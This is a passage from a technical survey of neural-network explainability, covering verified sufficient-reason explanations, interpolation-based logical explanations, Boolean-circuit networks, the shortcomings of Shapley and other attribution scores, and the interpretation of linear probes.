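This condition accounts for the features' combined effect, so the program can free the whole group at once. It then looks for the largest group that satisfies the condition.

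*FAME* reports explanations of this type for a ResNet, a deep convolutional network, trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small colour photographs. Its cautious bounds guarantee that the explanations are sufficient within the chosen domain, but the explanations may include features that an exact verifier would drop. To measure how many extra features remain, the researchers search for counterexamples that prove particular features necessary, and can use VeriX+ to test the rest.

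### When the verifier runs out of time

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) reports that exact minimal explanations are hard to compute for networks with more than tens of ReLUs, unless the networks have few inputs. On larger networks, a verifier has to stop before answering some questions, and the explanation then depends on how the program treats those questions.

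One example is a network with nine inputs, trained on breast cancer data. The verifier proves that the first five features can vary without changing the label, and finds a counterexample for the sixth. It runs out of time on the seventh, frees the eighth, and runs out of time on the ninth. The usual loop keeps every feature it could not free, so the explanation consists of features 6, 7 and 9. Their values are certainly sufficient for the label, but the label may not depend on features 7 and 9.

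De Palma and colleagues instead mark feature 7 as unknown and let it vary while they test the others. The verifier now finds counterexamples for both 8 and 9. The new explanation has three features with counterexamples and one marked unknown, so a reader can distinguish the features shown to affect the decision from the one the verifier did not resolve. But the explanation is not minimal, because the first run proved that feature 8 can vary as long as 6, 7 and 9 keep their values.

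The method was also applied to a convolutional digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. The number of conceivable network states is about 69,000 digits long. For one handwritten digit, the usual explanation covered so much of the image that it was of little use. In the new explanation, the pixels with counterexamples covered only a small part of the image and suggested a recognisable way to turn the digit into another.

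This network came from research on certified training, which produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. An ordinary network of the same size would probably cause more timeouts. The result also covers only images in which no pixel changes by more than 0.25.

### Explanations made of inequalities

All these loops return a list of features that must keep their values. Such a list cannot express a relation between features, such as "the first feature is larger than the second", even if the decision depends on one. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) presents a method whose explanations can include these relations and which needs only one solver query.

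An SMT solver receives two statements: the input equals the sample, and the network gives the input a different label from the sample's. These cannot both be true, so the solver produces a proof of the contradiction. Craig interpolation then extracts a formula from the proof. The formula contains only input variables, is true of the sample, and still contradicts the second statement. Every input that satisfies it therefore gets the sample's label.

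An earlier version of this method failed on deep networks because the solver had to consider both states of every ReLU. Kolárik and colleagues use the network state at the sample to reduce this work. They can guide a neuron, so that the solver tries its state at the sample first but can still consider the other. They can also fix a neuron, which removes the other state from the problem. To keep the explanation correct, they then add the condition that puts the neuron in its fixed state.

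Their small example has three inputs between 0 and 4 and two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

The network chooses the first class if $h_1 - 4h_2 \ge 0$. At the sample $(1, 1, 3)$, the first neuron is on and the second is off, so the network chooses the first class. Fixing both neurons adds the conditions

$$2x_1 + x_3 > 0 \quad \text{AND} \quad x_2 \le x_1 + x_3$$

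Under these conditions $h_2$ is zero and $h_1$ is positive, so the two inequalities already guarantee the label.

A sufficient reason for the same decision must fix two of the three inputs at their sample values, and any two are enough. The pair of inequalities covers every input that these three reasons cover, and many others. It leaves out some inputs of the first class, such as $(1, 2.5, 1)$, where the second neuron is on but too weak to change the label. Fixing every neuron confines the explanation to a single region of the kind that Chu and colleagues' OpenBox method lists.

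The experiments used fully connected networks with 50 neurons per hidden layer, up to 14 hidden layers for images and up to eight for medical data. The researchers explained 100 decisions for each dataset. Each explanation had a time limit of five minutes for medical data, ten for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 15 for traffic signs.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Neither guided nor fixed | Never finished on networks with more than four layers |
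| All neurons guided | Much faster, though the solver still had the entire network to deal with |
| All neurons fixed | Best on medical data and traffic signs, but ran out of time on deeper MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks |
| Some neurons fixed, all guided | Usually best or second best |

In the last method, the researchers find a nearby input with a different label and do not fix the neurons whose state differs between the two inputs. VeriX was much slower than the new methods on images, but slightly faster on data about heart attack risk. With 200 neurons per layer, more of the methods ran out of time.

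On the heart attack networks with one to four layers, the explanation with all neurons fixed always covered every input that the guided one did, although fixing neurons might be expected to make explanations narrower. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that interpolation generalises more easily from the simpler formula. This comparison used an interpolation algorithm that stays fairly close to the sample. With more general algorithms, often neither explanation contained the other.

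These explanations can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX's. The largest of the 50-neuron networks has about 190,000 parameters, which fit in less than one megabyte, so the explanation of one decision can be far larger than the network.

Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations remain large and complex, but argue that people can still interpret them through pictures, which a program can produce in seconds. One picture shows how much the pixels of a digit can darken without changing the label. However, such a picture displays only one of the inputs that the formula covers, so looking at it is not equivalent to reading the formula.

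### Networks trained to be logical

Researchers can also avoid the heavy computation by training a different kind of network. Truth-table networks limit each unit to a few binary inputs, so a short table can list the unit's output for every combination of inputs. In differentiable logic-gate networks, training chooses a gate such as AND or XOR for each node.

*Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* (Li, Kratsios and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network in which each node has adjustable probabilities for which two earlier nodes it reads and which of the 16 possible two-input gates it applies. Training changes these probabilities gradually. Sampling a pair of inputs and a gate for every node always gives a valid Boolean circuit, however training has changed the probabilities.

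The researchers trained this model on complete truth tables and checked whether it reproduced every row. It scored 97.1%, compared with 98.7% to 99.9% for ordinary ReLU networks. Because the training data contained every row, the test measured how well the models fit a function, not how well they generalise.

Li and colleagues also checked how many neurons in the ordinary networks take at most two values across all 0/1 inputs, and so could represent a true/false statement. Only about 10% did in the first hidden layer, and 20% did on average. They see this as a reason to doubt that ordinary networks compute in a Boolean way.

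The shortfall network for loans is a counterexample to the strongest reading of that claim. Its hidden neuron fails the test because it counts missing conditions and can output 0, 1 or 2, yet the network computes $I$ AND $D$ without error. Counting is understandable even though it isn't a logic gate.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, learn a circuit first and then build a ReLU network from it. Their program goes through up to 20 rounds:

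1. It looks at which examples the current circuit gets wrong and selects a few input bits whose reversal most often changes whether the circuit is wrong.
2. It makes a small truth table over those bits, deciding each row by majority.
3. A program called Espresso turns the table into a short OR of ANDs.
4. An XOR combines this formula with the current circuit, which reverses the labels that the formula marks as errors.

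A small group of ReLU neurons then replaces each gate. On 0/1 inputs, the group for a two-input AND reduces to $\mathrm{ReLU}(I + D - 1)$, which is the hidden neuron of the pass network.

On random Boolean functions with 12 to 23 input bits, the new method's accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 99.3%. The best result came when the function depended on eight bits and the program could select eight at a time. A conventionally trained ReLU network of matching size reached 72.7% on that task, but conventional training did better in seven of the eleven settings. With 21 input bits and all of the roughly two million rows used for training, the new method took about 26 minutes and reached 90.4%, while the conventional network made no errors.

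The ReLU network is guaranteed to match its circuit on every 0/1 input, but not on other inputs, and Ghoukasian and Kratsios warn that further training can break this guarantee. The guarantee also does not imply that the circuit gives correct answers for the task, since it applies to the network with 60.6% accuracy as well as the one with 99.3%.

None of this explains a network already trained in the ordinary way. Suppose a bank trains a logical model on the same loan data as its existing network, and both are 99% accurate. The two could still disagree about up to 2% of applicants. To use the logical model's circuit as an exact explanation of the existing network, the bank would have to prove that the two always agree, which brings back the original difficulty. If they do not always agree, the bank can replace the existing network with the logical model, and the circuit will then explain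 the new decisions.

### The distance to language models

The sizes in these studies are hard to compare because the explanations guarantee different things.

| Study | Network | Where the explanation holds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 59 step units, 256 black-or-white pixels | All $2^{256}$ images | How the neurons produce the labels |
| Kolárik and colleagues | Up to 14 layers of 50 ReLUs, up to 3,072 inputs | All inputs that satisfy the formula | Other inputs with the same label |
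| De Palma and colleagues | About 230,000 ReLUs, 784 pixels | Images close to one digit | Pixels on which the verifier ran out of time |
| Ghoukasian and Kratsios | Networks built from circuits, up to 23 input bits | All 0/1 inputs | Any network trained in the ordinary way |

None of these networks is a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer's attention layers multiply activations by one another and rescale them with a smooth function. Fixing which neurons are on therefore doesn't make the network linear, so Snyder and Vishwanath's construction no longer produces linear inequalities. Kolárik and colleagues say their method can enclose such functions between linear bounds, but their experiments used only ReLU networks. The bounds would keep the explanations correct, although the explanations might cover fewer inputs.

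Language models are also much larger. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 900,000 times as many as the largest of Kolárik and colleagues' 50-neuron networks. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it would have about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens, compared with about $10^{77}$ images in Shi and colleagues' domain. A language model also generates its reply one token at a time, so a 500-token reply involves 500 decisions, each with its own sufficient reasons.

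## Do attribution scores identify the inputs that settled a decision?

Feature attribution works on far larger networks than any exact method, because a program can calculate or estimate the scores by running the network or taking its gradients. Because of what the methods calculate, however, a large score does not reliably show that a feature settled the decision, nor does a zero reliably show that it played no part.

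### Four ways to score a feature

The simplest score is the gradient, which is the slope of the network's output at the input in question:

$$\mathrm{Grad}_j(x) = \frac{\partial N}{\partial x_j}(x)$$

The gradient for feature $j$ measures the effect of a very small change in that feature. For the loan applicant with low income and high debt, the pass network's hidden neuron is off, and a small change does not switch it on, so income and debt both get a gradient of 0. In the shortfall network, both get a gradient of 1.

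Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline input $b$, such as an all-black image. It follows the straight line from $b$ to $x$ and adds up the slopes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial N}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Suppose the pass network approves an applicant, and the baseline is someone with low income and high debt. Along the line from the baseline to the applicant, the slope for each input is 0 on the first half and 1 on the second, so income and debt each get 0.5. These add up to the full rise in the score, from −0.5 to 0.5. The two gradients at the applicant's position add up to 2, which does not match any change in the score.

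The choice of baseline can change the scores. With the same baseline, a refused applicant with low income and low debt gets a score of 0 for both features. If the baseline is instead someone with high income and low debt, income gets −1 and debt gets 0. Low income is sufficient for this refusal, but the scores show this only with the second baseline.

LIME draws inputs $z$ from around $x$ and fits a linear function to the network's outputs on them:

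$$\min_{a,\,w}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\big(N(z) - a - w\cdot z\big)^2\right] + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The weights $w$ are the scores, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty that keeps them small. Without a penalty, and with all four combinations of income and debt equally likely, the best fit to the pass network is $-0.75 + 0.5I + 0.5D$. A higher income raises the network's score by 1 if debt is low and by 0 if it is high, and LIME's weight of 0.5 is the average of these two effects.

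Shapley scores come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The players are now the features, and the value of a set $S$ of features is the expected output when only those features are known:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\right]$$

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big)$$

An equivalent procedure is to reveal the features one at a time in a random order and record the change in the expected output when feature $j$ is revealed. The score $\phi_j$ is the average change over all orders. SHAP estimates these scores.

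*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) defines two axioms that distinguish these methods. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline's average output. It is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

| Method | What a score measures | Complete | Linear | Zero for an ignored feature |
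|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a tiny change at this input | No | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change in output between baseline and input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Slope of the best linear fit nearby | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley | Average shift in the expected output when the feature becomes known | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entries for LIME and Shapley assume that the features vary independently and that the program uses enough samples to make random error negligible. Shapley scores also satisfy a symmetry axiom, which gives equal scores to features that contribute equally to every set. Together, such axioms allow only one way of dividing up a given $v$, which is much of their appeal, but they do not determine which $v$ to use.

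### When the average and the guarantee disagree

If $f$ is the label itself, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, then $v(S)$ is the probability of approval given the values of the features in $S$. A set of values is sufficient for a decision exactly when this probability equals the final label. Revealing another feature then leaves the probability unchanged. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) point out in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that a Shapley score therefore comes entirely from sets that are not yet sufficient.

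For the refused applicant with low income and low debt, the probability of approval starts at 1/4. Revealing the low debt first raises it to 1/2, and revealing the low income then lowers it to 0. In the opposite order, income lowers it to 0 at once and debt has no effect. Averaged over the two orders, income's score is −0.375 and debt's is +0.125. Debt gets a nonzero score even though low income is the only sufficient reason for this refusal. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature like debt irrelevant because it appears in no sufficient reason for the decision.

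Huang and Marques-Silva's own three-feature example is the selector that networks A and B compute. A four-feature example, which Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) give in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, has an irrelevant feature with a non-zero score and a relevant feature with a score of zero in the same decision. The function is

$$f = \begin{cases} x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 0\\ x_1 & \text{if } x_3 = 1 \text{ and } x_4 = 0\\ x_2 & \text{if } x_3 = 1 \text{ and } x_4 = 1\end{cases}$$

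The input $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ has label 0. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0, all three cases give 0, so these two values are a sufficient reason. The values $x_2 = 0$ and $x_4 = 1$ are also a sufficient reason, because $x_4 = 1$ excludes the one case that does not depend on $x_2$. These are the only sufficient reasons, so $x_3$ is irrelevant and $x_4$ is relevant.

The next table calculates the score of $x_3$, with all sixteen inputs equally likely.

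| Features already known | $v$ before | $v$ after revealing $x_3$ | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| $x_1$ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| $x_2$ | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| $x_4$ | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| $x_1, x_4$ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| $x_2, x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/12 |
| $x_1, x_2, x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The changes, each multiplied by its weight, add up to 1/12, or about 0.083. The change is 0 only in the three rows where the known features are already sufficient.

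The score of $x_4$ is zero because its effects cancel. If only $x_1$ is known, revealing $x_4$ raises the probability of label 1 by 1/8, and if only $x_2$ is known, it lowers the probability by 1/8. If $x_3$ is known as well, the two changes are +1/4 and −1/4. In all other cases, revealing $x_4$ does not change the probability. A user who took the zero to mean that $x_4$ played no part in the decision would overlook one of the two sufficient reasons.

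### How common are these cases?

Huang and Marques-Silva checked all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables on all 16 inputs, a total of 1,048,576 decisions.

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one, ignoring signs | 61.72% | 105,184 |
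| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant one has zero, in the same decision | 3.96% | 5,728 |

A function is included in these percentages if a mismatch occurs for even one input, which makes the more serious mismatches look more common than they are. A relevant feature has a score of zero in at most 4% of the decisions, and an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in at most 10%.

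Most of these functions are also arbitrary truth tables that nobody would train a network to compute. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore trained decision trees on six standard datasets as well. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of decisions, depending on the dataset. No relevant feature got a score of zero in any of the six.

In a follow-up paper, Huang and Marques-Silva prove that all these mismatches also occur with larger numbers of features. For any number from four upwards, there is a function and an input for which an irrelevant feature has the largest score. This shows that the problem doesn't disappear in larger models, but not that it is common there. With five features, for example, the proof guarantees that at least 14 of the more than four billion possible functions have a relevant feature that scores zero. They describe these lower bounds as loose.

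### Is a mismatch an error?

A defender of Shapley scores can reply that the score is calculated correctly but misread. Low debt raises the average applicant's chances from 1/4 to 1/2. Telling a refused applicant that low debt counted in their favour but low income outweighed it is accurate, and arguably more helpful than not mentioning debt. The score also violates no axiom. The axiom about features without influence requires a score of zero only if revealing the feature never changes $v$.

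Relevance also has a weakness, because it is all or nothing. A pixel that affects the label in just one of $2^{256}$ combinations can be as relevant as one that affects it in half of them. A Shapley score would distinguish the two.

Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate part of this reply. They consider a decision with label 0 in which an irrelevant feature has a positive score, and they warn against concluding that the feature could help to change the label, because an irrelevant feature is never necessary to keep or change a label. They also quote a claim from earlier work on these scores that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get a contribution of 0. Readers of that claim could reasonably expect the scores to identify the features that mattered to a particular decision.

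Ignoring scores that point away from the actual label would not fix the problem. Another function in the follow-up paper outputs $x_1$ if $x_3$ is 1, and $x_1$ AND $x_2$ otherwise. At $(0, 0, 1)$ the label is 0, and $x_2$ gets a score of −0.042, which points towards that label. But $x_2$ is irrelevant, because $x_1 = 0$ guarantees a label of 0 by itself.

The reply defends the score convincingly, but it also implies that the score doesn't identify what settled a decision. A Shapley score describes how knowing a feature shifts an average, so it also depends on who is included in the average. If 90% of applicants had low debt instead of half, the refused applicant's score for debt would fall from 0.125 to 0.025, even though the classifier, the applicant and the sufficient reason would be unchanged.

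Correlated features make this dependence stronger. Suppose everyone over forty has a high income and nobody else does. An applicant's age then reveals their income, so age and income get the same score, −1/6 each for our refused applicant, even though the age neuron has an outgoing weight of zero. A program can avoid this by drawing the unknown features independently of the known ones, which gives age a score of 0 again. But the average then includes applicants who do not exist, such as people over forty with a low income.

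### Exact scores from a tractable circuit

Calculating a Shapley score directly from its definition takes exponential time, because there are $2^{n-1}$ sets $S$ for each feature. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* that polynomial time is enough if the classifier is a deterministic and decomposable circuit. Their proof turns the calculation into a counting problem, which these two properties make fast to solve.

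The weight of a set depends only on its size, so it is enough to know the sum of $v(S)$ over all sets of each size $k$. Let $A_s$ be the number of inputs that have label 1 and agree with $x$ on exactly $s$ features. Such an input contributes to $v(S)$ only if it agrees with $x$ on all of $S$, and it does so for $\binom{s}{k}$ sets of size $k$. With all inputs equally likely,

$$\sum_{|S| = k} v(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-k}} \sum_{s} \binom{s}{k} A_s$$

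In the four-feature example, the counts $A_0$ to $A_4$ are 1, 2, 2, 1 and 0, and the sum over all pairs of features is $(2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3)/4 = 5/4$. To score one feature, the program repeats the calculation with that feature fixed at its actual value and then at the opposite value.

A program can find the counts in one pass through the circuit. At a decomposable AND, it multiplies the counts of the parts and adds their numbers of agreements. At a deterministic OR, it adds the counts.

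Compiling a network like those of Shi and colleagues produces a single circuit that provides both sufficient reasons and exact Shapley scores.

Conversely, a fast way to calculate Shapley scores would give a fast way to count the inputs that get label 1. Because the scores are complete, they sum to the label minus the average output over all inputs, and that average gives the count. Arenas and colleagues conclude that calculating the scores is intractable for circuits that lack either property, including ordinary ORs of ANDs.

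Shapley scores are sometimes hard even to approximate. For an OR of ANDs, a fast randomised program can estimate the number of inputs with label 1 to any desired accuracy. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under widely believed assumptions, no such program exists for Shapley scores, even if the formula has no negations and at most two variables in each AND. Determining which of two features has the higher score is also intractable.

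In practice, SHAP estimates the scores from samples, which adds another source of error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared its estimates with exact Shapley scores for 3,200 decisions by their decision trees, and the two ranked the features in the same order in only 3.53% of them. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a tiny error can reverse two nearly equal scores. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports the more worrying result that SHAP marked some inputs as relevant although all their connections to the hidden layer had a weight of zero. If the inputs are independent, the exact score of such an input is 0, so SHAP's score itself is wrong.

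### Scores built from sufficient reasons

Some researchers have tried to combine the two approaches by keeping the Shapley formula and replacing the average with a guarantee. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an overview of this work. Their corrected score uses

$$v_a(S) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values in } S \text{ are sufficient for the label}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

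The corrected score resembles the indices that political scientists use to measure voting power. A feature gets credit for each ordering of the features in which revealing it completes a sufficient set. Its score is zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

| Feature in the four-feature example | In a sufficient reason? | Shapley score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | In one of two | −1/8 | 1/6 |
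| $x_2$ | In both | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x_3$ | No | 1/12 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | In one of two | 0 | 1/6 |

This fixes both mismatches, but the corrected scores are never negative, so they cannot show that low debt counted in an applicant's favour. They also share the disadvantages of sufficient reasons, such as treating an image of static as a counterexample.

Scores that give zero to every irrelevant feature are also harder to calculate than ordinary Shapley scores. Deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete even for deterministic, decomposable circuits, on which ordinary Shapley scores take polynomial time. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) concludes that no such score can be tractable, even for very simple classifiers. The same obstacle applies to the scores in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025), which also considers the Banzhaf index, another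 measure of voting power.

nuSHAP, a tool that *The Explanation Game -- Rekindled* (2025) compares with SHAP, estimates the corrected scores by sampling. For complex models, it counts a set of values as sufficient if a sample of inputs contains no counterexample, which is much weaker than a proof. If the sample is the training data and the features are continuous, it may contain no other applicant with exactly the same income. Income alone then passes the test, whatever the network does.

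Létoffé and colleagues compared the five highest-ranked features from the two tools on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical rankings. The average overlap ranged from 0 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 0.84 for a classifier trained on the small iris dataset. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is an exaggeration given the iris result. Low overlap does not show which ranking is better, because the two tools estimate different quantities.

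They argue that researchers should reassess the most significant published conclusions drawn from SHAP. The counterexamples justify this for studies that used the scores to identify which features determined individual decisions. The case is weaker for studies that only wanted a rough summary of average effects. Restricting SHAP to smooth models would not remove the problem, because *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) constructs similar counterexamples from continuous functions whose output cannot change abruptly.

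### Do attributions predict what a network would do?

Readers of attribution scores may care less about sufficient reasons than about what would happen if a feature changed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear attribution methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, cannot reliably show this either.

Their theorem concerns a user who knows the attribution for one input and wants to decide between two hypotheses about the network's behaviour near that input, for example that the output rises with income or that it falls. It makes two assumptions:

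- The feature can take a range of values around the input, and the baseline distribution gives some probability to values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in either way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions, every test based on the attribution satisfies

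$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of accepting the second hypothesis when it is true, and specificity is the corresponding probability for the first. Guessing with a coin achieves equality, so the attribution has no advantage over guessing that holds for every model in the class.

The proof relies on the completeness and linearity axioms. If a network's score depends only on income, these axioms require income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score over the baseline. Two networks can give the applicant the same score even though, near the applicant's income, one network's score rises with income and the other's falls. Changing the networks' outputs for incomes far from the applicant's can make their baseline averages equal too. Income then receives the same attribution in both networks, although a small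 raise would increase one score and lower the other.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions may still be informative for the networks that training usually produces. It also doesn't cover the loan classifier on 0/1 inputs, because it requires features with more than a few possible values. Nor does it apply to gradients, because they are not complete. For small enough changes to the input, a gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature, but it can fail for larger changes.

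Bilodeau and colleagues then tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They checked whether the attribution scores predicted if raising the feature would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

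The test of direction was somewhat unfair to SHAP. It treated a score above some threshold as a prediction that raising the feature would increase the output. But in a linear model, the Shapley score is the weight multiplied by the feature's distance from its average, so an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative score for income when a higher income would help. The test would get the direction wrong here, although a user who took the average into account could recover it. The poor results show that the common reading of the sign is unreliable, but not that the scores contain no information about trained networks. The theorem is unaffected, since it covers every possible way of using the score.

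Retraining a network can also change its attribution scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that, when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. If two features carry almost the same information, equally accurate networks can rely on either one, so a ranking that stays the same across networks must be wrong about some of them. This matters to a researcher who wants to draw conclusions about the data from a network's scores, but it is less of a problem for an applicant, whose decision came from one particular network.

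For questions about what a network would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running it on many altered inputs. In their example, the model's output can't change faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, the search detects such an effect more than 90% of the time. It gives no false positives, because it reports an effect only when an altered input has produced one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. If the search finds nothing, an effect may still exist, and ruling it out requires a proof from a verifier.

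## What does a successful probe show about a decision?

Running a network on altered inputs shows how its output changes, but not what information its hidden neurons carry. Researchers look for that information with probes, small classifiers that predict a chosen property from a layer's activations.

### Training and scoring

Suppose the property is whether a sentence is in the past tense, with $z = 1$ if it is and $z = 0$ otherwise. A linear probe turns a layer's activations $h$ on the sentence into a probability:

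$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the bias $b$ to minimise a sum over the training sentences $i$,

$$-\sum_i \big[z_i \log p(h_i) + (1 - z_i)\log(1 - p(h_i))\big]$$

which penalises the probe most when it is confident and wrong.

The probe flags a sentence when $p(h)$ reaches a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of sentences lacking the property that are flagged anyway. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but makes the probe miss more sentences that have the property. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common score that doesn't depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a random sentence with the property scores higher than a random sentence without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

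### Accuracy measures how accessible a property is

A network computes its activations from the input, so they cannot hold any information that the input lacks. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(z;\, h(x)) \le I(z;\, x)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A layer can discard information or rearrange it, but it cannot add any.

Rearranging information can still make a property accessible to a linear probe. No linear probe can read XOR from two raw inputs $A$ and $B$, for the same reason that no single step unit can compute it. But in the XOR network built from three step units, the two hidden neurons are both on exactly when XOR is true, so a linear probe on the hidden layer is always right. The probe works even though the hidden layer has less information than the raw inputs, since it no longer distinguishes $A = 1, B = 0$ from $A = 0, B = 1$.

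A stronger probe, with a hidden layer of its own, could learn XOR from the raw inputs, so its perfect accuracy would reveal nothing about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this problem. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vector that ELMo, a language model, produces for that word in a sentence. For comparison, they created a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

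| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the large one is nearly as accurate on random tags as on real ones. In a second task, predicting which word each word grammatically depends on, a probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

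Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be slightly more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control task, so the best possible probe for the control task only memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the activations, which reflects how hard the property is to learn as well as how well the trained probe performs.

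Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

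### Decodable but unused

A selective probe shows that a layer makes the property accessible, but not whether later layers use it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some of the networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task.

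The probes detected tense about equally well whether or not tense varied in the training pairs. For one architecture, accuracy was 82.9% when the pairs had mixed tenses and 82.8% when all were in the past tense. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

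Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which a network compares the first letters of two strings made of *a*s and *b*s. They inserted a *c* somewhere after the first letter in a random half of the strings. Probes could detect the *c* well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

A probe's failure may be more informative than its success, since a network is unlikely to rely on something its activations don't contain. But failure rules out only the kinds of readout that the researcher tried. For example, a linear probe can't read XOR from two neurons that hold $A$ and $B$, but the next layer can compute XOR from them and base the decision on it.

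### Removing the property

If a network uses a property, deleting it from the activations should change the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They train a linear probe for the property and remove the direction $w$ that it reads:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

They then train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label. They then pass the altered activations to BERT's word-prediction layer.

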